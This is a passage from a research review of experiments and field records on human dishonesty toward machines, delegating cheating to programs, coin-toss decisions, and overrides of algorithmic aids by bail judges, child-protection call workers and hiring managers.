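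Hiding the rules mainly made the lies bigger. Among students who lied to the algorithm, the average lie grew from 2.4 points to 3.7, an increase too large to be due to chance. With a human checker, it grew from 2.3 points to 3.1. There is weaker evidence that people tell bigger lies to an algorithm than to a human when the rules are hidden, because that comparison used groups of 22 and 17 liars and had a p-value of 0.044. The result held when the researchers included the honest students, but the groups were still small.

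Someone who knows the rules can see that a smaller lie is safer, but a liar who doesn't know them has less reason to stop at 4. The same would be true with a human checker, so this doesn't explain why the increase was larger with the algorithm. Protte and Mir Djawadi suggest that lying to a machine under hidden rules may feel more like gambling than like doing something wrong.

### Leaving the lie to a machine

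People can also get a machine to lie for them. In the first study in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), 597 Americans saw ten die rolls on a screen and earned 1 cent for each point they reported. Some reported the rolls themselves, and the rest used one of three ways to instruct a simple program to report for them.

| How people reported | Honest |
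|---|---|
| Entered the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Told the program what to report for each number | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train the program | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty rates were similar to those in the first study.

Nearly all the people who entered their own rolls were honest, even though they were also reporting to a computer, so doing so does not always lead to widespread lying. But they had little to gain, since the rolls were the same for everyone and lying could add at most 25 cents. They may also have realized that the researchers could see the rolls.

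The dial result probably overstates how many people set out to cheat. The study counted participants as honest only if they chose the "maximize accuracy" end and counted the other six settings as cheating, although nobody had told participants exactly what each setting would do. The main findings still held when the researchers instead measured how much people overreported.

Köbis and colleagues also had 390 people write plain-language instructions for both a human and a machine. About a quarter of the instructions asked for cheating, with no clear difference between those for the human and those for the machine. In a similar experiment on tax reporting, people wanted the machine to declare 83% of their income and the human 85%. How vaguely people could express their wishes mattered much more than whether they were instructing a machine.

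A doctor who types a false creatinine value into a form is much like someone who had to state each false number. Someone who used the dial is more like a manager who tells an assistant to get an application approved without saying how.

### Shame, detection and excuses

Lying to a machine may be easier because nobody is there to think less of the liar. The bold claims in Zurich fit this explanation, since ten wins out of ten would look suspicious to a person. Cohn and colleagues also described the experiment to 156 other people, who expected to care much less about the experimenter's opinion when reporting to the voice system than to a person. But they were only imagining the situation and might have behaved differently in it. In *AI increases unethical consumer behavior due to reduced anticipatory guilt*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2022) offer the related explanation that people expect to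 feel less guilty. They found that giving a machine humanlike features reduced misconduct, whereas a recorded human voice had made little difference in Zurich.

At Paderborn, students who knew the rules lied about as much to the human checker as to the algorithm. This doesn't rule out shame as an explanation, because the two conditions may have differed too little in human contact to test its effect. All the students entered their reports on a computer, and an experimenter looked at the winner's card even when the algorithm was in charge.

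There is less evidence that people lie to machines because they doubt that machines can detect lies. In Zurich, neither the person nor the machine could detect one, and students who disliked risk cheated about as much as the others. Kim and colleagues also ruled out beliefs about the ability to detect misconduct as the cause of their effect. In Paderborn, most students thought that humans made more errors than machines, yet they told the biggest lies to the algorithm with hidden rules. Beliefs about errors may still matter when there is a real check. After adjustment for other factors, students' lies were about 0.8 points bigger when the checker was the one they considered more error-prone. For most students that was the human, so this belief would tend to make them tell bigger lies to people.

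Vague instructions may give people an excuse, because they can benefit from a lie without spelling it out. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Tempted to cheat?* compares the dial to asking someone to "minimize my tax burden" and looking the other way. If the excuse depends on not knowing what the program will do, explaining the program should reduce cheating. Engelmann, Kirfel and colleagues tested this with 788 people in *Framing, not transparency, reduces cheating in algorithmic delegation*, using a similar dial that ran from 1 (fully accurate) to 7 (maximum overreporting). Some participants could preview the reports that each setting would produce. They used the preview and predicted their payments more accurately, but cheated just as much. Their average setting was 4.3, compared with 4.1 without the preview.

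Participants cheated less when the ends of the dial read "maximize honesty" and "maximize cheating" instead of "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". The average setting fell from 4.8 to 3.6, and the share choosing complete accuracy rose from 11% to 30%, although 20% still chose maximum cheating. People's excuses therefore seem to depend more on what they call the act than on ignorance of how the program works. But some participants may have thought that maximizing profit was allowed, which would be a reasonable mistake in a paid online task. Participants rated high settings as more morally permissible under the neutral labels.

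### What these experiments leave untested

None of these experiments tests whether distrust of a machine's advice leads operators to falsify its inputs. The machines recorded, checked or passed on reports, but gave no advice. Participants lied for their own gain, from a few cents to a small chance of €90, and had no professional duty to report accurately.

It is hard to say whether people lie more or less readily at work than in these experiments. Loan officers who enter false figures and doctors who falsify patient data risk their careers, which should deter many of them. But a doctor who lies to help a dying patient has a much better excuse than a participant who lies to earn 20 francs.

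The same coin tosses could be used in a direct test. Each operator would toss a coin in private and enter the result into a decision aid that scores a third person, earning nothing from the outcome. The researchers would tell a randomly chosen half of the operators that the aid is often wrong. If that half reported more favourable tosses than the others, distrust would be the likely cause. The participants need not be students. In *Do Scientists Tell The Truth*, Drupp, Khadjavi and Voss (2022) used a four-toss version with more than 1,300 scientists, paying €5 for each reported tail.

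## Experiments and surveys on deciding by coin toss

A doctor who trusts neither a decision aid nor their own judgment about a patient could toss a coin and act on the result. Psychologists have tested when people accept decisions made this way, mostly using invented emergencies and accidents.

### The case for leaving a choice to chance

The theorist Jon Elster distinguishes indifference, as when a diner likes fish and steak equally, from indeterminacy, as when a doctor with one kidney and two equally strong candidates may be deciding who lives. In *Decisions by coin toss*, Keren and Teigen (2010) build on this distinction and argue that tossing a coin is the most sensible way to make some life-and-death choices.

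Tossing a coin is quick, whereas doctors who keep searching for a reason to prefer one of two dying patients may lose both. Elster thinks people generally search too long for reasons, which he calls "an addiction to reason" (quoted in Jaffé, Douneva and Greifeneder, 2020, *Solve the dilemma by spinning a penny?*). In a custody dispute, for example, a long inquiry into which parent is slightly better can itself harm the family.

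A coin toss is also impartial, whereas a doctor may unknowingly prefer a patient who resembles them. It is fair in the sense that the philosopher John Broome describes, because everybody gets an equal chance. Broome discusses an American trial over an 1841 shipwreck, after which people on an overcrowded lifeboat threw others overboard. The judge condemned the killings because nobody had drawn lots.

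Erdélyi, Erdélyi and Estivill-Castro (2021) also argue, in *Randomized Classifiers vs Human Decision-Makers*, that people who learn exactly how a decision aid works can shape a case to suit it. They compare this to matching pennies, a game in which two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. A player with a predictable pattern will lose to an observant opponent, so the best strategy is to choose at random.

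If a bank approves every applicant who scores 600 or more and refuses the rest, a loan officer can turn a refusal into an approval by adding one point to a score of 599. If the chance of approval instead rises steadily from 0% at 595 to 100% at 605, the extra point raises it by only 10 percentage points. Small lies then achieve less, but officers have a reason to lie for more customers, and the bank refuses some applicants while approving others with the same score.

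The usual objection to a coin is that people affected by a serious decision are owed reasons and somebody who will answer for it, and a coin can provide neither. A doctor who tosses one is responsible for choosing to toss it, but Keren and Teigen find it hard to say who is responsible for the result. The reasons for each option may also look equal only because nobody has examined them closely, and a coin gives a tired doctor an easy way to stop thinking. A private toss is also easy to fake. Bodenschatz, Uhl and Walkowitz (2021), in *Autonomous systems in ethical dilemmas*, point out that a person would need something like a notary to prove that a draw was honest, while a computer can carry out the draw and keep a record that others can check.

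### Judges who tossed coins

Two American judges have been disciplined for deciding by coin toss. In New York, Judge Alan Friess let a repeat offender in a pickpocket case toss a coin for the sentence. Time magazine reported that heads meant 30 days in jail and tails meant 20, and that the coin came up tails. According to Keren and Teigen, the judge was censured, and the critics objected to the method rather than the length of the sentence. Keren and Teigen also describe a Michigan judge who tossed a coin to decide where two girls would spend Christmas. The state's supreme court publicly reprimanded the judge, saying that the judge had damaged public trust.

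A similar case reached the Virginia Supreme Court in 2007. Two parents could not agree who should have the better part of a divided holiday with their child, so Judge James Michael Shull twice tossed a coin in the courtroom to decide. Shull said that neither parent had objected, and that he meant the toss to push them into an agreement by showing that a ruling would be just as random. Keenan (2007), in *Judicial Inquiry and Review Commission of Virginia v. James Michael Shull*, wrote for the court that such a toss suggests that courts ignore the merits of cases and could make it harder for the parties to accept the ruling.

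The court removed Shull from office only partly because of the coin toss. In another case, he had twice made a woman lower her trousers in court to show a wound, which the court considered worse. His removal therefore doesn't show how Virginia would punish a coin toss alone.

None of the three disputes was a good case for a coin toss. A kidney cannot go to two patients, but a judge torn between 20 and 30 days can choose 25, and parents can take turns having the better part of a holiday. Erdélyi and colleagues note that chance is accepted in American federal courts, which typically assign cases to judges at random to prevent manipulation. A defendant's sentence may therefore depend partly on luck, but the judge still has to give reasons for it. Elster explains this attitude by saying that "rather than accept the limits of reason, we prefer the rituals of reason".

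### Equal reasons, but no coin

Keren and Teigen tested whether ordinary people share the courts' attitude. In their first experiment, 119 Dutch students read about a 69-year-old woman and a 32-year-old man whose cars had collided. Both would die without intensive care, and the hospital had only one free unit. One doctor wanted to save the woman because the man had caused the crash. Another wanted to save the man because he had longer to live. A third thought the two arguments equally strong.

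About half the students judged whether one argument was stronger or the two were equal, and 59.0% of this group said they were equal. The others read that the third doctor recommended a coin toss, then chose between saving the woman, saving the man and tossing the coin. Only 17.2% of them chose the coin.

The researchers repeated this comparison with other instructions and stories. In one version, students had to say what was fairest. In another, a hospital had one kidney for two patients. John, 50, had a 75% chance of a successful transplant, and Robert, 57, had an 85% chance. Two milder stories were about whose name should come first on a scientific article and whether two friends should go to a play or a concert.

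| Decision | Participants | Judged the reasons equal | Chose the coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 119 | 59.0% | 17.2% |
| Intensive care, fairest choice | 90 | 75.6% | 35.6% |
| Kidney | 152 | 52.6% | 26.3% |
| First author | 127 | 42.2% | 30.2% |
| Play or concert | 159 | 42.3% | 51.9% |

Different people answered the two questions, so nobody directly contradicted themselves. But if the two groups in the first experiment were alike, at least 42% of people (59.0 minus 17.2) thought the reasons were equal and still rejected the coin. That is about seven in ten of those who thought the reasons were equal. In the kidney case, that share is at least half.

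Rejecting the coin can be rational, because a doctor makes no mistake by picking a patient if the reasons for saving each are equal. But picking is less fair than tossing a coin, because people do not pick evenly. Of the 48 students who chose a patient in the first experiment, 31 chose the man. With a doctor drawn from these students, the woman would have had a 35% chance of survival, compared with 50% with a coin toss.

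### What makes a coin more acceptable

The table suggests that people reject coins mainly when lives are at stake. For the article and the evening out, the gap between the two columns was small enough to be due to chance. But those two stories differ from the medical ones in more than their stakes, and changing the stakes within one story made little difference. In a version of the intensive-care story with two units, one modern and one old, the patient sent to the old unit still had a 40% chance of survival, compared with 80% in the modern one. In this version, 29% of students chose the coin, compared with 31% in the original.

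Some students may have rejected the coin because they hoped to find a better reason for choosing. To test this, Keren and Teigen made it clearer that the doctors were stuck. In the usual story, with the woman's age changed to 59, 23% chose the coin, compared with 48% when both doctors were adamant and 40% when the third doctor asked whether anyone had a better idea than a coin. This hope seems to explain part of the resistance, though more than half still refused the coin in each version.

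Another experiment removed the reasons by making both victims middle-aged women and not mentioning who had caused the crash. People who saw only this case rated the acceptability of a coin toss at 3.0 out of 10, about the same as the 3.3 that others gave it in the original case. The ratings differed substantially only when people could compare the two cases. Those who rated the two women after the original case gave the coin 5.5, while those who rated the original case after the two women gave it 1.7. A doctor usually faces one such case at a time, so 3.0 is probably the more realistic rating for the two women.

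How the method was described made a larger difference. With the same patients and the same three choices, 30% of people would "toss a coin", 67% would "use a random device", and 78% would "give an equal chance" to both. Only about 40 people saw each wording, but the gap between the coin and either alternative is too large to be due to chance. Keren and Teigen conclude that people approve of giving patients an equal chance in principle but dislike tossing a coin to do it.

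People's objection to the coin does not seem to come from a belief that other methods are more random. When the doctors had already agreed to use a random procedure, the coin ranked ahead of drawing names and choosing a hospital room at random. Of 81 people, 28 put the coin first, but 24 put first asking a nurse to decide, which is hardly random.

People also rated a coin toss as more acceptable when they had reason to suspect the doctor of favoritism. In the kidney story, its average rating rose from 3.7 to 5.5 out of 10 when the doctor was a distant relative of one patient. Even then, people found a direct decision by the doctor about as acceptable as the coin toss.

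### Who tosses the coin

People may feel less responsible when someone else tosses the coin. Keren and Teigen describe an experiment by Beattie and colleagues (1994) in which people imagined being the trustee of an estate and having to decide which of two daughters would get a valuable piano. 63% preferred that someone they knew toss a coin, and 29% preferred to decide themselves. Who gets a piano matters less than who gets a kidney, so the experiment does not show how much difference it would make in a hospital if someone else tossed the coin.

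*Losing a coin toss makes it feel less fair* (Young, 2025) describes 11 studies by Furrer, Wilson and Gilbert with almost 6,000 people. Participants believed that a coin toss would give one of two people something pleasant and the other something unpleasant, such as holding a hand in ice water. Losers thought the procedure less fair when they had not tossed the coin themselves, although who tossed it could not affect their chances. Explaining that the tosser was also chosen at random did not reduce this feeling, but asking people for a reasoned response instead of a gut reaction did.

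Judging by this evidence, a defendant who gets the longer sentence would probably resent it less after tossing the coin in person, as Friess allowed. An unconscious patient in an emergency room can't toss the coin, and the family would have to accept somebody else's toss.

### Letting a computer choose at random

Bodenschatz and colleagues found considerable support for randomizing even when people could choose a less harmful option than chance. In their laboratory experiment, German students earned an average of €8.70 for a tedious task, about an hour's wage for a student assistant. One student in each group of four then had to cancel the earnings of either one of the others or the remaining two, or let a computer choose, with a 50% chance of each outcome.

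| What the decider chose | Hypothetical (52 deciders) | Real money (50 deciders) |
|---|---|---|
| One person loses | 55.8% | 48% |
| Computer chooses at random | 34.6% | 46% |
| Two people lose | 9.6% | 6% |

If the aim is to reduce losses, tossing a coin is a mistake, because an average of 1.5 people lose their earnings instead of one. But the toss gives all three people the same 50% chance of losing, while choosing the smaller loss means one person is certain to lose. Someone who cares about equal chances could reasonably accept the extra loss.

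The researchers suggest that randomizing appeals more when the consequences are real, but with groups this small, the difference between 34.6% and 46% could easily be due to chance. The experiment gives firmer evidence that some people still support randomizing when the consequences are real.

The instructions said deciders would learn whom they had harmed even if they randomized, so randomizing would not spare them that knowledge. To find out whether randomizing had moral appeal, Bodenschatz and colleagues asked 72 other students to divide 100 points among three deciders according to how moral their choices were. The one who randomized received 45.1 points on average, and the one who took money from a single person 43.6. The researchers conclude that deciders randomized for moral reasons rather than to avoid deciding. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because other people's approval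 doesn't show why a decider randomized, and a person can be glad to avoid a decision and also think it right to do so.

They then surveyed American adults online, which brought the total to 935 participants. In one story, a self-driving car had to kill either one pedestrian or two, and 30.6% of 389 people wanted it to choose at random. In the other, an algorithm could send a specialist to only one of two COVID-19 patients. One was 50 and had a 75% chance of survival, and the other was 59 and had an 85% chance. Of 372 people, 51.1% wanted a random draw. More people accepted chance when neither choice was clearly less harmful, which fits the argument for deciding such choices at random.

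### Self-driving cars and impartial rules

Much of the public debate about such choices comes from the Moral Machine Experiment, an online study in which 2.3 million participants chose whom a self-driving car should kill in an unavoidable accident. They tended to spare the young over the old. But they could choose only between two victims or groups of victims, so nobody could ask for equal treatment.

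Bigman and Gray, in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), added the option of treating young and old equally. According to Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, 77.3% of people in one of their studies and 61.1% in another wanted the car to do this. Without that option, a majority had favored sparing the young.

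However, the word "equally" does not specify what the car should do. Paulo and colleagues argue that people mainly want impartiality, which means only that personal characteristics should not influence the choice. A car could be impartial by choosing at random, staying on course whoever is in the way, or alternating between the two options from one accident to the next. Only the random choice gives both people in a particular accident an equal chance.

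To compare these rules, researchers gave 102 people nine dilemmas each. Every dilemma offered two victims and one impartial rule. The victims differed in age, gender or social status (for example, a doctor and a homeless person).

| Impartial rule offered | Chose the rule | | Victims differed in | Chose the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inaction | 76.1% | | Gender | 89.5% |
| Random choice | 67.0% | | Social status | 73.5% |
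| Alternation | 61.1% | | Age | 41.2% |

Inaction was the most popular rule, so some people who supported randomizing in other studies may have wanted impartiality and had no other way to express it. But the participants never chose directly between inaction and chance. The age result is much lower than in Bigman and Gray's studies, perhaps because people like the idea of equal treatment more than any specific way of carrying it out.

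Doing nothing would not help a doctor who has two patients and one free intensive-care unit, because both patients would die. The nearest equivalent to doing nothing might be to treat whoever arrived first. This also ignores age and status, but it favours patients who live near the hospital.

### Why the results differ

The findings conflict less than the researchers' conclusions suggest. In Keren and Teigen's life-and-death stories, the share of people who chose a coin ranged from 17% to 48%, and the German laboratory's figures of 34.6% and 46% fall within that range. Keren and Teigen emphasize how many people reject the coin even though they think the reasons are equal, while Bodenschatz and colleagues emphasize how many accept chance even though one choice does less harm.

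The remaining difference may come largely from wording. Bodenschatz and colleagues adapted their COVID-19 story from Keren and Teigen's kidney story, with almost the same ages and the same percentages. In the COVID-19 story, 51.1% of people chose a "random draw", compared with 26.3% who chose to "toss a coin" for the kidney. Keren and Teigen produced a larger gap, about 37 percentage points, just by replacing "toss a coin" with "use a random device", so wording could account for the whole difference. But the two studies also differed in country, decade and topic, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of wording.

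It may also matter that an algorithm was making the draw. A doctor who tosses a coin seems to be giving up part of the job, whereas few people expect a program to agonize over a patient. A program's designers also choose its rule in advance, for strangers they will never meet, which makes equal treatment easier to defend. Neither team tested this by comparing the same draw made by a doctor and by a computer. Erdélyi and colleagues report a positive attitude towards randomized machine decisions in surveys of 207 people, but these used small convenience samples, including teachers at technology workshops and visitors to a university open day. Many of their questions were about how much of a decision to automate, and someone who wants a machine to assess visa applications may not want it to decide them by lot.

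These explanations would fit the moral objections to algorithms seen in the experiments on machine advice. People may object to a machine that weighs one life against another but accept one that does not compare them.

### A coin that reveals a preference

People sometimes toss a coin without intending to obey it. Jaffé and colleagues distinguish using a coin to make the decision from using it as a catalyst, where the person notices how they feel about the result and acts on that feeling. Someone who is disappointed when the coin lands on "take the new job" may conclude that they want to stay.

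In a survey of 461 people from a German online panel, 46% had tossed a coin to make a decision. Of these, 82% had at some time felt something like relief or disappointment at the result, and 65% had suddenly known what they wanted. The last time they tossed a coin, 55% did what it indicated, 24% did the opposite, and 21% made no decision.

Jaffé and colleagues then asked people to describe a difficult decision they were facing and showed some of them a virtual coin toss. The instructions stressed that the decision remained theirs, but 57% of 106 people at a Swiss university and 71% of 177 people from the German panel did not want to use a coin. The researchers showed them the toss anyway, and most reported a feeling about it (77% at the university and 68% in the panel). At the university, 45% did not want a coin for decisions that affected only themselves, compared with 71% for decisions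 that also affected others.

A person's feeling about the result of a coin toss does not prove a hidden preference. Someone torn between two good jobs might be disappointed by either result, because each means giving up the other job. These studies also did not test whether the feelings led to better decisions.

In another study, 126 people put their chance of using a coin at about 32% for hypothetical choices, such as which hotel to book. For a real decision of their own, their willingness to use any random aid was only about 17%. This drop seems to conflict with the German laboratory experiment, where real money did not reduce support for randomizing. But most of the real decisions were important to the people who described them, while the hypothetical ones were small, so importance could explain the difference. The laboratory participants were also distributing a loss among strangers,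 which makes fairness a stronger reason to use chance than it is in choosing a hotel.

The economist Steven Levitt studied people who let a coin influence real decisions. According to Jaffé and colleagues, undecided people went online, described a decision, such as whether to make a change in their lives, and saw a virtual coin toss. Levitt contacted them again two and six months later. Those whose coin had come up for change were more likely to have made the change than those whose coin had come up against it.

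This result suggests that the coin toss influenced at least some people's decisions. If it had only helped people discover what they already wanted, about equal shares of the two groups would have made the change, because chance alone determined which result each person saw. However, the participants were already undecided, so they may be unusually willing to follow a coin.

If a doctor using a decision aid lets a coin decide a yes-or-no case, the expected accuracy is halfway between that of following the aid and that of overriding it. If the doctor uses the coin only to find out which answer feels right, the decision is no more accurate than the doctor's own judgment.

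### From a distrusted machine to a coin

None of these experiments gave people a decision aid's recommendation and let them toss a coin instead, so the idea that distrust of a machine leads operators to use a coin is an inference. It is plausible for an operator who doubts both the aid and their own judgment. An operator who distrusts only the machine could more simply override it.

Distrust of machines could make a coin less appealing. Keren and Teigen compare a coin to an extreme form of mechanical decision aid, and people are often suspicious of such aids even when they are known to work well. A doctor who dislikes a formula because it offers no explanation and can't be held responsible has the same reasons to dislike a coin, which is also less accurate than a good formula. In the kidney experiment, the coin was more acceptable because people distrusted a human, the doctor who was related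 to one of the patients.

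## Records of overrides in courts, child protection, hiring and hospitals

Overrides at work usually leave a record, such as when a judge jails a defendant whom the aid would release or a hospital passes over patients on a transplant list. These records cover many thousands of decisions by people who know their jobs and often have private information, which participants in most laboratory experiments lacked. But the records rarely show what would have happened if the operator had followed the aid, so it is hard to tell whether an override was a mistake.

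### The outcome nobody sees

The problem is clearest in bail decisions, where a decision aid may estimate the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or commit another crime before trial. A court sees these outcomes only for the defendants it releases, because a defendant held in jail can't miss a court date.

Suppose an aid would release the 80 of 100 defendants with the lowest scores. A judge also releases 80, but swaps 10 of the aid's choices for 10 others. Of the judge's 80, 13 get into trouble. For the aid's 80, the court sees outcomes only for the 70 whom both would release, and 10 of those get into trouble. The other 10 are in jail, and anywhere from none to all of them might have got into trouble if released. The aid's total would therefore be between 10 and 20, so the judge's 13 could be better or worse.

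Using the results of released defendants with the same scores to fill the gap would be risky, because the judge may have jailed these 10 for a good reason that the score leaves out.

Researchers can get around this problem if a court assigns cases to judges more or less at random. Each judge then receives, on average, the same mix of defendants, so lenient judges' records show what happens when they release people whom strict judges would jail. Suppose a strict judge releases 80% of low-scoring defendants, and 12% of those released get into trouble. A lenient judge releases 90%, and 13% get into trouble. If the trend continues in a straight line, a judge who released every low-scoring defendant would see 14% get into trouble. That is also the estimate for an aid that would release exactly that group. The estimate is more reliable if some judges already release nearly everyone in the group,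 because it then requires less extrapolation.

### Bail judges

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 cases that 62 bail judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic American city between 2016 and 2020. The city's decision aid gave each defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. It recommended detention for anyone who scored 6 for new arrests, about 16% of cases. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain, or 18% overall.

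To separate skill from strictness, the researchers compared each judge with the aid at the judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 85% of defendants, they estimated how many would have got into trouble if the judge had released the 85% the aid scored lowest. On this measure, a judge who is stricter than the aid but ranks defendants in the same order would do as well as the aid.

About 90% of judges did worse than the aid. On average, human discretion raised the share of released defendants who missed court or faced a new arrest by 2.4 percentage points, to about 16%. At least 87% of judges still did worse when the researchers extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and made no assumption about the remaining defendants. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) kept the 90% figure in the final version, published in the *Review of Economic Studies*.

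The researchers also estimate that 69% of judges did worse than a lottery that released the same share of defendants. This can happen only if the people a judge jails are, on average, safer than the people the judge releases. The 69% estimate is much less certain than the 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 41% to 97%.

Disagreement about the goal probably doesn't explain these results, because the law allowed judges to consider only the risk of misconduct before trial. A judge might still care more about violence than about missed court dates, but 91% of judges did worse than the aid even when the researchers weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society.

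### The judges who beat the aid

The remaining 10% of judges did better than the aid. Results for individual judges were too noisy to identify this group exactly, so Angelova and colleagues put judges with at least a 90% probability of being worse than the aid in a weaker group and everyone else in a stronger group. Misconduct among defendants released by the stronger group was about 1.5 percentage points lower than under the aid, while misconduct among those released by the weaker group was 3.5 points higher.

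Both groups of judges overrode the aid about equally often and at similar scores. Years of experience, political party and a past career as a prosecutor made no detectable difference to which group a judge was in, but former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the stronger group. Luck does not explain the gap, because judges' performance in the first half of their cases predicted their performance in the second half (correlation of 0.64 after adjusting for noise).

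The difference seems to come from how judges used information that the aid did not use. The researchers trained a model to predict each group's decisions from the same facts as the aid. If judges had followed these predictions, both groups would have done slightly worse than the aid, by about the same amount. The stronger judges' actual decisions were better than the predicted ones, which suggests that they made good use of other facts, while the weaker judges' decisions were worse.

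Judges had little other information. They usually decided from a written report, before a video hearing typically lasting less than five minutes. The report included details that the aid did not use, such as a description of the alleged crime, the defendant's address and any warnings from a pretrial officer. Weaker judges were less willing than stronger ones to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although these facts predicted little. They were more willing to release people with a warning on file, even though warnings predicted misconduct. In a survey, the weaker judges gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race, while the stronger ones gave more to mental health, drug use and financial resources.

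The weaker judges also reacted more to other defendants' cases. After a hearing for someone arrested for a homicide or other serious violent crime while on bail, they jailed more low-risk defendants, with no detectable reduction in misconduct. The vivid earlier case had almost no bearing on the next defendant's risk.

### Elections and excuses

Judges may also follow or override an aid because of how the decision will look. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then soon returned to their usual behaviour. Misconduct rates hardly changed. The judges were probably responding to the greater career risk of releasing a defendant against the aid's advice just before an election, rather than to a brief change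 in their trust in the aid.

A recommendation can also make leniency safer for the judge. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received explicit recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that judges changed their decisions even where the predicted risk stayed the same. Albright suggests that recommendations change the consequences judges face for certain decisions. Judges who can use the advice as an excuse may override it less often, even if they don't think it is any more accurate.

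### A child-protection hotline with wrong scores

The bail judges' aid worked as its designers intended. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers at a child-protection hotline were shown wrong risk scores because of a technical fault, and they often did not follow them.

Call workers in Allegheny County decide whether to send a report of child abuse or neglect for investigation. They know what the caller said and can look up county records on the family, which contain hundreds of items. In August 2016 the county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses these records to score, from 1 to 20, the risk that the authorities will later remove a child from the home or that somebody will report the child again. If the removal score is 18 or higher for any child in the family, the tool labels the case a "mandatory screen-in". A worker then needs a supervisor's approval to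 decline an investigation.

The county later discovered that database queries had been returning zero for some nonzero values. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the scores workers had seen with the scores they should have seen. Most were the same or close, but some errors were large enough to wrongly remove or add the mandatory label.

Workers did not follow the displayed scores blindly. Among cases with displayed scores from 11 to 15, they sent almost 60% of those with understated scores for investigation and only about 30% of the others. Of all cases with a mandatory label, they sent 66% for investigation, compared with 57% of those that had the label by mistake. Cases that should have had the label went to investigation at about the same rate whatever the displayed score, even when it was more than 12 points too low.

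The investigators' findings suggest that these overrides were sound. Among the investigated cases with displayed scores from 11 to 15, investigators accepted for services more than half of those whose scores were understated, compared with 15% of the others. Acceptance for services is another professional's judgment and does not prove abuse. Here too, outcomes are missing for the families whom the workers screened out, because nobody visited them.

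The workers didn't need to know that the software was faulty, because they had heard the caller's account and the county's records still contained the correct facts. Many had also made these decisions for years without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether workers who had always made them with the tool would have done as well.

Workers took some account of the tool. In a later paper with the same main title, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova report that after the tool arrived, the share of cases investigated rose from 65% to 77% among those that deserved the mandatory label and fell from 61% to 49% among the rest. Investigators also accepted a slightly larger share of the investigated cases for services.

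The later paper adds two cautions. The fault did not affect cases at random, since Fogliato and colleagues could partly predict the size of the error from other facts about the case. Losing a family's history changes the score only if the family has a recorded history. Families with understated scores were therefore probably at higher risk than others with the same displayed score, and workers may have responded to that risk without noticing any error. The evidence is also weaker for scores that were too high, because only 41 cases wrongly received the mandatory label. Workers seemed more likely to send these cases for investigation than similar cases without the label, and investigators seemed less likely to find that services were needed. This may reflect over-reliance, but 41 cases are too few to be sure.

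### Why a fault is a reason to allow overrides

Tests of a decision aid measure its accuracy when its inputs are correct. A fault like the one in Allegheny County can make the aid wrong in many cases at once and go unnoticed for months. If the tool had decided alone, every understated score would have counted against an investigation. The call workers could protect some of the children whose scores were too low because they had another source for the same facts, without which they could not have known that a score was wrong.

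This argument is compatible with the bail results. The Allegheny research shows that people can compensate for a faulty tool, but not that the workers were more accurate than the tool would have been without the fault. A county could reasonably expect overrides to reduce accuracy somewhat when the tool works properly and still keep them as protection against faults.

The workers' decisions also had smaller racial gaps than the tool alone would have produced. They sent 62% of cases involving Black children for investigation and 53% of other cases. If the county had instead investigated the same number of cases, choosing those with the highest displayed scores, the figures would have been 66% and 51%. Determining which set of decisions was more accurate would require knowing what was happening in the homes that nobody visited.

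### Managers who overruled a job test

Employers never see how a rejected applicant would have done the job, so hiring records have the same gap as bail records. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2017) studied 15 firms that hired for the same kind of low-skilled service work, similar to data entry or call-centre jobs. An online test rated applicants green, yellow or red, from best to worst. The firms encouraged hiring managers to consider the rating but let them hire whomever they preferred.

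The researchers judged hires mainly by how long they stayed. Half of the workers who left did so within 99 days, the first several weeks of which were paid training. Workers hired after the firms introduced the test stayed about 25% longer than those hired before, so the test evidently provided useful information.

A manager made an exception by hiring a yellow applicant over a green one, or a red applicant over a yellow or green one. The researchers counted every such pair and divided the total by the largest number possible. Suppose five green, three yellow and two red applicants compete for three jobs. A manager who hires two greens and a yellow makes three exceptions, because three greens are passed over for the yellow. Hiring both reds and one yellow would make 19 exceptions, the maximum, so the first manager's exception rate is 3/19, or about 16%. In the real applicant pools, the average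 rate was 22%.

Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. Among managers at the same location with similar applicants, an exception rate one standard deviation higher was associated with stays about 6% shorter. The test lengthened stays by about 26% at a location with an average exception rate, but by only about 9% at a location one standard deviation above the average.

Frequent exceptions might still have been sensible if some managers kept getting unusually weak green applicants. Hoffman and colleagues checked this by comparing applicants whom a manager first passed over and hired in a later month with those hired ahead of them. Passed-over greens stayed in the job about 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them, and passed-over yellows about 12% longer. Passed-over greens also stayed 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, but that difference could be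 due to chance. This comparison may make the test look better than it is, because managers presumably went back to the most promising people they had passed over.

The firms' records did not include job offers, so some apparent exceptions were probably applicants rated yellow who were hired after greens had turned the job down. But the pattern also held in pools with at least as many greens as jobs, where this is less likely. Managers also did not seem to be accepting shorter stays in return for faster work, since exceptions brought no detectable gain in output per hour in the six firms that recorded it.

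These managers generally did not supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their hiring mistakes. The jobs were also simple and involved no teamwork. A manager's own impression could be more useful in hiring for complex work.

### Drug-safety alerts

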